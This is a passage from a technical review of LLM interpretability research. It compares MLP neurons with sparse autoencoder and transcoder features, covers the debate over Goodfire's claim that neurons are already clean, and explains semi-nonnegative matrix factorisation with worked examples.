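|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Automatic description (higher is better) | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal (higher is better) | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

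In the automatic description test, a language model summarises what activates a feature, then uses the summary to predict whether the feature will be active on new text. The SAE's lead over neurons falls from 0.066 to 0.010 when only the ten most active neurons count, and from 0.072 to 0.010 in Gemma-2-2B. Weak activations therefore account for most of the difference between neurons and SAE features on this test.

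Absorption measures how many features share a simple concept, such as words that start with S. Neurons did better than SAEs, but so did the random layer, so a good score is weak evidence of interpretability. Sparse probing hardly distinguishes the methods either. Ye and colleagues call neurons comparable or slightly better, but SAEs were slightly ahead in the two middle layers that the paper reports in most detail. The random layer came close to both.

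The SAEs led most clearly in spurious correlation removal, which measures how well features separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. Ye and colleagues found these scores highly unstable and advise treating them as supplementary.

One of the researchers also inspected 50 random units of each kind from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B without knowing which kind each unit was. The researcher read the ten texts that activated each unit most and looked for a pattern, finding one for 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons in the top-ten version, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from surface patterns such as a particular word. For every method, between 8 and 11 units responded to a broader concept.

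Neurons and SAE features were about equally interpretable in this sample, but the annotator could make no sense of about 70% of each. Dunefsky and colleagues had judged 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable in a different model, so these counts are more useful for comparing methods within one study than for estimating how much of a model people can understand.

### One neuron as two features

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so a list of its strongest activations may mix the two. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

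When the gate value $g_i$ is large, the nonlinearity leaves it almost unchanged, so the activation is close to the product $g_i u_i$. A little algebra gives the inputs that make this product large:

$$g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g_i + u_i)^2 - (g_i - u_i)^2\right]$$

When the gate value is positive, the activation is strongly positive if the layer's input points along $w^{\text{gate}}_i + w^{\text{in}}_i$, which makes $g_i + u_i$ large, and strongly negative if it points along $w^{\text{gate}}_i - w^{\text{in}}_i$, which makes $g_i - u_i$ large. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these two directions are roughly perpendicular and that strong activations of either sign are about equally common. A neuron that seems to have two unrelated meanings may have one for each sign.

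The next step is to keep the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values for each token and set the others to zero. The researchers mostly used a $k$ of 32, 64 or 128, in layers with about 6,000 to 21,500 neurons. They did not tie $k$ to a fixed activation threshold because typical activations in some models are ten times larger in late layers than in early ones. The pruned layer has the same form as a transcoder, with a short list of active units for each token and one input direction and one output direction for each unit.

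### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that many features in trained transcoders looked like copies of single neurons. To count them, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions each have a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (depending on the analysis) to the corresponding direction of the same neuron. Matches this close are essentially impossible by chance. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, even the best match among 20,000 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.09.

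They looked for neuron features in 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9% of the features in one Google transcoder were neuron features, but they produced 63.8% of all feature activations. Among the transcoders that cover one layer at a time, neuron features' share of activations at this depth ranged from 47% in Qwen 3 1.7B to 83% in Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 3 4B, their share was close to zero in the early layers and passed 50% around the middle.

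The Gemma figures rise steadily with model size. The transcoders all had about 262,000 features, while the larger models had more neurons per layer, so a larger share of each transcoder's features could match a neuron. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have cleaner neurons.

Ye and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In a Gemma-2-2B transcoder, only 3.2% of features closely matched a neuron and 66% resembled none. However, they counted features instead of activations, required a similarity of 0.9 and examined a layer halfway through the model, where neuron features are only starting to become common. Matched neurons were also easier to interpret. The annotator recognised a pattern in 23 of 50 neurons that had a close match in the transcoder, and in 9 of 50 that had no match.

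Neuron features are imperfect copies of their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron. It seems to be active in only some of the contexts where the neuron is active.

The share of neuron features also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained several of their own for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with dictionaries of 32,000 to 1 million features. In these transcoders, neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations.

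### Testing whether the other features are real

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP layer's outputs on ordinary text without computing them in the same way. To check, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. A Jacobian is a table showing how quickly each output changes as each input changes slightly. If raising the third input by 0.01 raises the fifth output by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. Each active transcoder feature contributes its own part of the transcoder's Jacobian, so they could measure how much different groups of features contributed to the match with the MLP.

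In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. In the late layers, keeping an equal number of the MLP's own neurons did as well as the full transcoder or better.

Combining neurons does not by itself lower this score. In an idealised layer whose active neurons have equal strength and perpendicular directions, a feature that averages the directions of several active neurons matches the Jacobian as well as a single neuron does. So the low score is a real problem for the remaining features, not just a result of mixing neurons. But the test covers only small changes to the input, and the researchers did not check whether larger interventions on the features have the effects the transcoder predicts.

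They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seeds, and looked for each feature's counterpart in the other transcoder.

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a counterpart | Neuron features | Neuron features with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of the neuron features in the smallest and largest dictionaries had a counterpart. Among the other features, only about 9% had one in the smallest dictionary and about 1% in the largest. Increasing the dictionary size from 256,000 features to 1 million added only 1,600 stable features. The total of 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 units, counting each neuron once for each sign.

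Still, about half of the stable features in the largest dictionary were not neuron features. Some of these may be groups of neurons that the model really uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what the corresponding features represent in transcoders trained by another common method.

Many of the unstable features had also hardly moved during training. In one dictionary of 262,000 features, the typical non-neuron feature still had a similarity of 0.48 to its random starting direction, compared with almost zero for neuron features. But with the other training method, most active features moved a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

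Features can also match neurons because of how they were initialized. When the researchers initialized each feature near a neuron's input direction, the share that resembled a neuron on the input side after training rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the layer about equally well, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

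### What pruned neurons lose

To find out how much of the model's behaviour the strongest activations explain, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP layers with pruned versions. They used KL divergence to measure how far this shifted the model's next-token probabilities, and also measured the fraction of each layer's output variance that the pruned version did not explain.

Simply removing the weaker activations worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained fraction of the variance was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model's extra normalisation step after each MLP layer. They then trained a matrix to correct the output of each pruned layer. With this correction, the KL divergence was lower than with transcoders, both in Gemma 3 4B and in other models, but the unexplained variance was still substantially higher.

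The correction adds only about 6.6 million weights per layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 features. But its training included the KL divergence, while the usual transcoder objective includes only reconstruction and sparsity. The result shows that a few strong activations carry most of what the model needs for its predictions. Neurons might no longer outperform transcoders if the transcoders had the same extra training.

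Neurons also became harder to interpret at lower activations. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to decide which unit a held-out excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts were each unit's strongest, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

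The largest difference was for bigrams, pairs of words such as "social security". On 113 more general probing tasks, the best single neuron had scored 0.01 to 0.07 AUC higher than the best transcoder feature in all eight models compared. But transcoders had consistently scored higher on bigrams, so the researchers built a harder test with 1,500 of them. A probe had to distinguish texts containing "social security" from texts with "security" not preceded by "social", or "social" not followed by "security".

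In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neurons had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for transcoder features. The researchers then checked which text in a large sample activated each chosen unit most. This text contained the target bigram in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and 0.0% for neurons. The neurons carried some information about the bigram but responded more strongly to other things, as in the French example.

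Other transcoders did much worse. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder scored 2.6%, and one whose training also required smaller parts of its dictionary to work on their own scored 21.7%. Qwen's neurons scored 0.6%. Transcoders can learn features for bigrams that no single neuron represents cleanly, but many transcoders don't learn them.

The number of neurons matters too. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs called experts. Its experts have about 90,000 neurons per layer in total, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. The texts that most strongly activated its best neurons contained the target bigram in 20.1% of cases. A model with more neurons may be able to use more of them for specific word pairs.

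### Goodfire's case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes a much broader claim. Its author, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons and now argues that the field misread it. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

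According to Cammarata, most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that extend one meaning into related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and Shabalin and Piotrowski split neurons the same way. The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. For instance, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons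 interpretable. Better models and tools may have contributed to the difference, but the two figures also use different definitions.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues determined how many roles a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouping these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This standard differs from asking whether the texts that activate a neuron seem alike, because two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic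 even by this standard.

They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model using the descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing text that activated a neuron from random text. Another model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token, and these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

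The 95% figure is the least informative of these because random text is an easy comparison. The description "US states" would usually be enough to distinguish passages about Colorado from random passages, even if the neuron didn't respond to any other state. The token-by-token test is harder to pass with a vague description.

### Replies to Goodfire

Cammarata's essay drew a mixed response. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, objected that the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers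 can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported for one mixture-of-experts model. The share also fell with size in the other three families of dense models, which have no experts and use every MLP neuron on every token.

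But a smaller percentage of a larger model's neurons can still be a larger number. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.33 million neurons, so 21.5% is roughly 287,000 for every token, about twenty times as many as in the smallest Gemma 3 model. Even if each neuron has a short and accurate description, nobody can understand a prediction by reading 287,000 descriptions.

Another objection is that a neuron's description may be accurate on the ordinary web text researchers use but miss a rare case that matters for safety. Tigges and colleagues' own examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet.

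Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, defend neurons by looking at what they add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Its automatic description covers only the inputs that activate it and doesn't mention John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

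This weakens the usual argument from polysemantic neurons, since a neuron with varied inputs can still have a consistent effect. But the neuron is still hard to use as a detector, because an active "John" neuron doesn't prove that the text is about hacking. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text and found that they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

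### When groups are needed

Much of the argument for using groups of neurons has rested on superposition, but groups may be necessary even if there is no superposition in MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) thinks that models near full capacity compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, and not in the neurons, because storing extra features in both places would create too much interference. Even if Linsefors is right, features can still be spread over several neurons, as in the earlier example of directions rotated by 45°.

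Combining neurons clearly helps to detect bigrams. Single neurons in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B detected them with an AUC of at most 0.89, but a probe with eight neurons reached at least 0.98 in each of the first six layers, close to the transcoder's score with eight features. The MLP activations therefore contained the information, spread over several neurons. However, a probe can find such a set only for a concept that the researcher has already thought of, and it does not show that the model uses the set as a unit.

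Recalling a fact also tends to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Someone who removed only the most important neuron might wrongly conclude that it had little to do with the fact.

In other cases, single neurons have clear roles, but the explanation depends on how they work together. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons respond to numbers in repeating patterns of different lengths, and no single neuron gives the sum. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

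Single neurons are most likely to be enough in the later layers, for strong activations, and when the aim is to find which parts of the model produced a particular answer. The evidence favours looking for groups of neurons in early layers, for specific word combinations, and for weaker activations. Groups are also needed when something can be identified from several polysemantic neurons together but not from any one of them, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found for the colour red. Cammarata considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

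## Factorising activations into groups of co-active neurons

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF) is a way to search a table of recorded activations for groups of neurons that tend to be active on the same tokens. It doesn't require a list of concepts, whereas a probe can find a group of neurons only for a concept the researcher already has in mind. Shafran and colleagues proposed SNMF for MLP activations in June 2025 and presented the paper at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

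### The three matrices

The first step is to run some text through the model and record one layer's MLP activations for every token. Placing these vectors side by side gives a matrix $A$ with one row per neuron and one column per token. SNMF approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Z \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times k}, \quad Y \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times n}, \quad Y \ge 0$$

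Here $d$ is the number of neurons, $n$ the number of tokens and $k$ the number of features, which the researcher chooses in advance. Each column $z_i$ of the feature matrix $Z$ gives every neuron a weight, so a column with few nonzero weights defines a group of neurons. Each row of the coefficient matrix $Y$ gives one feature's strength on every token. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared differences between $A$ and $ZY$.

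Suppose that a layer has four neurons and the text has four tokens. There are two features, $z_1 = (2, 1, 0, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 1, 3, -1)$, and their strengths on the four tokens are

$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Token 1 contains only the first feature, and token 2 contains it at double strength. Token 3 contains only the second feature, and token 4 contains both. Multiplying $Z$ by $Y$ gives the activations that a researcher would record:

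$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron 2, in the second row, is active on every token. Its activation is 1 on both token 1 and token 3, which have no feature in common, so anyone who studied this neuron alone would call it polysemantic. The other neurons distinguish the two features, because neuron 1 is active only when the first is present and neurons 3 and 4 only when the second is.

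If $Y$ is known, ordinary least squares recovers $Z$ as $AY^\top(YY^\top)^{-1}$. In this example,

$$AY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 2 \\ 7 & 3 \\ 3 & 6 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (YY^\top)^{-1} = \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry in the first matrix is the sum of a neuron's activations, weighted by a feature's strength. Neuron 3 has a value of 3 for the first feature, even though that feature doesn't include neuron 3, because token 4 contains both features. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for this overlap. Neuron 3's weights become (3·2 − 6)/11 = 0 and (−3 + 6·6)/11 = 3. Neuron 2's become (7·2 − 3)/11 = 1 and (−7 + 3·6)/11 = 1, so it belongs equally to both features. The other two rows are also exactly correct.

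### Nonnegative coefficients and signed weights

SNMF is based on nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), which requires every entry of $Z$ and $Y$ to be zero or more. Lee and Seung showed in 1999 that NMF could break images of faces into parts such as eyes and noses. The parts can only be added together, so if one part included a moustache, no other part could remove it from the faces that used that part. NMF therefore tends to fit better when each part contains only things that usually appear together.

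Suppose one token activates neurons 1 and 2, giving (1, 1, 0), and another activates neurons 1 and 3, giving (1, 0, 1). A method that allows negative coefficients can describe both with an average, (1, ½, ½), and a contrast, (0, ½, −½). The first token is the average plus the contrast, and the second is the average minus it. This reproduces both activations exactly, but the contrast is hard to interpret as one thing that is either present or absent. Requiring nonnegative coefficients rules out this decomposition, because the second token needs a coefficient of −1 on the contrast.

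NMF can't reproduce negative activations, because adding and multiplying nonnegative numbers never gives a negative one. Ding, Li and Jordan (2010) introduced SNMF, which allows negative entries in $Z$ but still requires $Y$ to be nonnegative. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explain this factorisation as a form of clustering. Each column of $Z$ is the centre of a cluster, and the coefficients in $Y$ are degrees of membership, so one token can belong to several clusters.

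Several familiar methods solve the same problem, $A \approx ZY$, under different constraints. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, set them side by side:

| Method | Constraint | How it describes a token |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Columns of $Z$ are perpendicular | Features added and subtracted |
| K-means clustering | One coefficient per token is 1, the rest are 0 | Membership of one cluster |
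| NMF | $Z \ge 0$ and $Y \ge 0$ | Features added, all neuron weights nonnegative |
| SNMF | $Y \ge 0$ | Features added, neuron weights of either sign |

Parekh and colleagues applied SNMF to the residual stream of an image-captioning model. They collected the model's vectors for one word, such as "dog", across many images and split them into 20 concepts. According to Barez and colleagues, Yun and others had already used a similar method in 2021 on the hidden states of BERT, an early Google language model.

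The closest precedent is the *NMF* function in Ecco, an open-source tool for examining transformers. The function factorises the activations of MLP neurons into ten groups by default. The documentation gives the example of reducing the more than 18,000 neurons of DistilGPT-2, a small version of GPT-2, to 32 groups. The function can also stack several layers into one matrix, so a group can contain neurons from different layers, whereas Shafran and colleagues factorise each layer separately.

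Ecco sets negative activations to zero and then applies plain NMF. This loses little information in GPT-2, whose neurons produce only small negative values. It would lose far more in a model with gated neurons, where about half of the strong activations are negative.

SNMF can also separate the meanings of a gated neuron whose positive and negative activations mean different things, because one feature can give the neuron a positive weight and another can give it a negative weight. Since coefficients can't be negative, the two meanings don't have to share a single direction, as they would in principal component analysis.

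However, negative weights weaken the argument that features represent parts. If one feature gives a neuron a weight of 3 and another gives it −3, the second can cancel the first, which NMF prevents. SNMF features are additive only in the sense that none has a negative strength.

### Fitting Z and Y

$Z$ and $Y$ are unknown, so the algorithm fills them with random numbers and improves them in turn. Shafran and colleagues give the procedure in an appendix. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses the procedure to erase knowledge from models and describes it in more detail.

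The entries of $Y$ start as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and those of $Z$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The main text of the original paper mistakenly swaps these distributions, which would start $Y$ with negative entries. Its appendix and the later paper both give the version described here.

Each round begins with the least-squares formula from the example, plus one small term:

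$$Z \leftarrow AY^\top (YY^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. If two features have the same strength on every token, $YY^\top$ has no inverse. If their strengths are nearly the same, small changes in the data cause large changes in $Z$. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal prevents both problems. Suslik and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-4}$.

A winner-take-all step then makes the groups small. In each column of $Z$, the algorithm keeps the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves each group with about 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. For GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons per layer, Shafran and colleagues kept 5%, or about 154.

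The algorithm then fixes the scale of $Y$ and $Z$, which the data can't determine because doubling a row of $Y$ and halving the matching column of $Z$ leaves their product unchanged. It divides each row of $Y$ by its length and multiplies the matching column of $Z$ by the same number. In the example, the first row of $Y$ has length √6, or about 2.45, so $z_1$ becomes (4.90, 2.45, 0, 0). Suslik and colleagues describe this step as scaling the rows of $Y$. The original appendix refers to columns instead, but the columns of $Y$ belong to tokens and have no counterpart in $Z$.

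Finally, the algorithm updates $Y$ with a rule from Ding and colleagues that cannot produce negative numbers:

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}$$

Multiplication ($\odot$), division and the square root all work entry by entry. $[M]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix $M$ and replaces the rest with zero. $[M]_-$ does the same for the negative entries and removes their minus signs. The product $Z^\top A$ measures how well each feature matches each token's real activations, and $Z^\top Z\,Y$ measures how well it matches the current reconstruction. The fraction is below 1, and the coefficient shrinks, if a feature matches the reconstruction better than the real activations; if it matches both equally, the fraction is 1 and the coefficient stays the same.

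In the example, token 3 has true coefficients of 0 and 1. If the current guess is 1 and 1 and $Z$ is correct, the matches to the real activations are 1 and 11, while the matches to the reconstruction are 6 and 12. The new coefficients are √(1/6) ≈ 0.41 and √(11/12) ≈ 0.96. Another round gives 0.24 and 0.96. The first coefficient keeps shrinking towards zero, more and more slowly, without ever reaching it.

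Multiplication also can't change a coefficient that is already zero, so $Y$ has to start above zero. Gillis and Kumar list this as one of several drawbacks of the rule. It can also divide by zero, and it converges much more slowly than solving for one row of $Y$ at a time, though each round takes almost as much computation. The rule never increases the error, but that doesn't guarantee that it ends at a point where no small change would reduce the error. The winner-take-all step weakens the guarantee further, since deleting weights can increase the error. Early in their project, Shafran and colleagues got similar results with another optimiser, projected gradient descent, which they mention as a possible replacement.

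Suslik and colleagues stop the algorithm when the error has not improved by more than $10^{-4}$ for 500 rounds, or after 20,000 rounds. No practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the best fit. Gillis and Kumar proved that SNMF is NP-hard even with a single feature, so the time needed to guarantee the best fit probably grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. For some matrices, no best fit exists.

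### Text, number of features and sparsity

To build $A$, Shafran and colleagues picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. If the sentences average 20 tokens, the 200 sentences give a matrix with about 4,000 columns. They factorised the activations from several layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, with $k$ set to 100, 200, 300 or 400.

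Shafran and colleagues compared settings with two scores. The detection score is positive if a feature matches sentences that fit its description more closely than it matches unrelated ones. The steering score, from 0 to 2, is high if amplifying the feature makes the model write fluently about the concept. Increasing the number of features, $k$, improved detection in most layers, but lowered it in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They suggest that $k$ may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer.

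The researchers also varied how many neurons each feature could keep. These are averages over the layers they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, six for detection and five for steering:

| Neurons kept per feature | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 143) | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| 5% (about 717) | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 10% (about 1,434) | 1.61 | 0.22 |

Shafran and colleagues conclude that keeping 1% is best on both measures. The steering results support this, since 1% scored highest in all five layers. The detection results are less clear, because 10% scored highest in four of the six layers and the higher average for 1% comes from the other two. The scores also vary greatly between features, and in the middle layers the standard deviation of the steering score is about as large as its mean. The researchers did not test values below 1%, so the comparison doesn't show whether 1% is small enough.

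Starting the factorisation from random numbers worked about as well as starting from k-means clusters or from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the best approximation when the coefficients can have either sign.

| Starting point | Detection | Steering | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.70 | 0.29 | 3,325 |
| SVD | 1.69 | 0.27 | 2,474 |
| K-means | 1.65 | 0.29 | 1,484 |

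The factorisation needed fewer than half as many rounds with a K-means start as with a random one, although the number of rounds varied widely between layers. This saving matters little for 200 sentences but could matter for a much larger matrix.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Like SNMF, an SAE rebuilds activation vectors as sums of features with nonnegative strengths, but the two methods impose sparsity in different places. An SAE limits only how many features are active on a token, whereas the SNMF procedure of Shafran and colleagues limits only how many neurons each feature uses. Parekh and colleagues, working with the residual stream, penalised large coefficients instead of limiting the size of each feature.

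SNMF feature matrices are also much smaller than SAEs. For Llama-3.1-8B, an SNMF feature matrix with $k = 100$ has 1.4 million entries, of which about 14,300 are nonzero. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used have 32,768 features and about 270 million weights.

An SAE's encoder can process new tokens in one step. SNMF has no encoder. $Y$ makes it easy to see which tokens produced a feature, but it covers only the tokens in $A$. To analyse new text, Parekh and colleagues keep the features fixed and search for the nonnegative coefficients that best reconstruct each new token's activations. For a fifth token in the example with activations (4, 3, 3, −1), this search gives coefficients of 2 and 1 if we ignore the small penalty they put on coefficients.

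Shafran and colleagues use a quicker measure, the cosine similarity between the feature and the token's activations. It is less precise when features share neurons. In the example, token 3 doesn't contain $z_1$, but their similarity is about 0.13 because both use neuron 2.

To compare the methods fairly, Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 features on the same sentences and the same MLP activations. They tried 18 configurations on each of 14 layers across two models, for a total of 252 SAEs, and saved ten versions of each. The SAEs' features were active on too many tokens when regularisation was weak, and many never activated when it was strong. SNMF worked on this small dataset without such a large search.

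This is a poor test of what SAEs can do with normal amounts of data. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda describes training SAEs with 16,384 features on a layer of 2,048 neurons. Training each one used 2 billion tokens and took about 12 hours on a single GPU. SAEs learn from small batches of tokens, so they can train on that much text without storing it all. The SNMF algorithm, by contrast, uses the whole matrix $A$ in every iteration.

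### Several factorisations can fit equally well

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that SNMF has found the right features. In the example, we can replace $z_1$ with $z_1 - ½z_2$, which is (2, ½, −1½, ½), and leave $z_2$ as it is. The coefficients then become

$$Y' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & 1 \\ ½ & 1 & 1 & 1½ \end{pmatrix}$$

All of these are nonnegative, and their product is still exactly $A$. But the first feature now involves all four neurons instead of two, and the second feature appears to be present on every token. Both versions have the same reconstruction error, but the original is better on sparsity because $z_1$ uses fewer neurons than its replacement.

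Plain NMF has only one possible factorisation under certain conditions. Barez and colleagues mention separability, which requires each feature to appear nearly alone in at least one example. Tokens 1 and 3 meet this condition, but the alternative factorisation still works because SNMF allows the weight of −1½. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) notes that many pairs of factors can usually fit the same data. It works out exactly when the true factors can be recovered for a related kind of autoencoder, but this result does not establish when SNMF with a winner-take-all step can recover them.

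Requiring nonnegative coefficients barely restricts the fit on its own. Gillis and Kumar proved that any factorisation with $k$ features and coefficients of either sign can be converted into one with $k + 1$ features and nonnegative coefficients. Suppose a token's activations equal $2z_1 - 3z_2$. If we add a third feature, $z_3 = -z_1 - z_2$, the three features sum to zero. Adding 3 to each coefficient then changes nothing, so the activations also equal $5z_1 + 0z_2 + 3z_3$. An SNMF with 100 features can therefore fit the data at least as well as the best unrestricted factorisation with 99. ReLU activations are never negative, so an exact factorisation of them doesn't need the extra feature.

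The winner-take-all step prevents this trick. The additional feature is minus the sum of all the others, so with 100 non-overlapping groups of 143 neurons it would need 14,300 neurons, almost the whole layer, but the step would keep only 143. Much of the interpretability of SNMF features must therefore come from the limit on group size, although nonnegativity is the usual argument for the method. Shafran and colleagues compared different limits but did not test the method without one, so their results can't separate the effect of the limit from that of nonnegativity.

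Because the algorithm starts from random numbers, different runs may also produce different features. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for separating the concepts in vision models, and classes both SNMF and ordinary SAEs as effective but unstable across repeated runs. Different sets of features can have the same average score, so the similar scores for random, SVD and k-means starts do not contradict this. A better check would be to match the features from separate runs one by one, as Bricken and colleagues did with SAEs and Shabalin and Piotrowski did with transcoders.

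### Whether features use few neurons

Every SNMF feature in Llama-3.1-8B has at most about 143 neurons because the algorithm deletes the rest. This limit is an assumption of the method, so the small size of the features isn't evidence that the model's neurons form small groups. A feature that depends on one neuron may gain many irrelevant ones, and a feature spread over 1,000 neurons loses most of them.

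Nanda's replication gives a reason to doubt the assumption, since about 92% of its SAE features were dense combinations of neurons. Nanda counted a feature as dense if its top ten neurons had less than 35% of the total squared decoder weight. A feature counted as a single-neuron feature if one neuron had more than 35% and the next nine had less than 10%. The result surprised Nanda, who had expected most features to use few neurons because only a few neurons fire on any given input.

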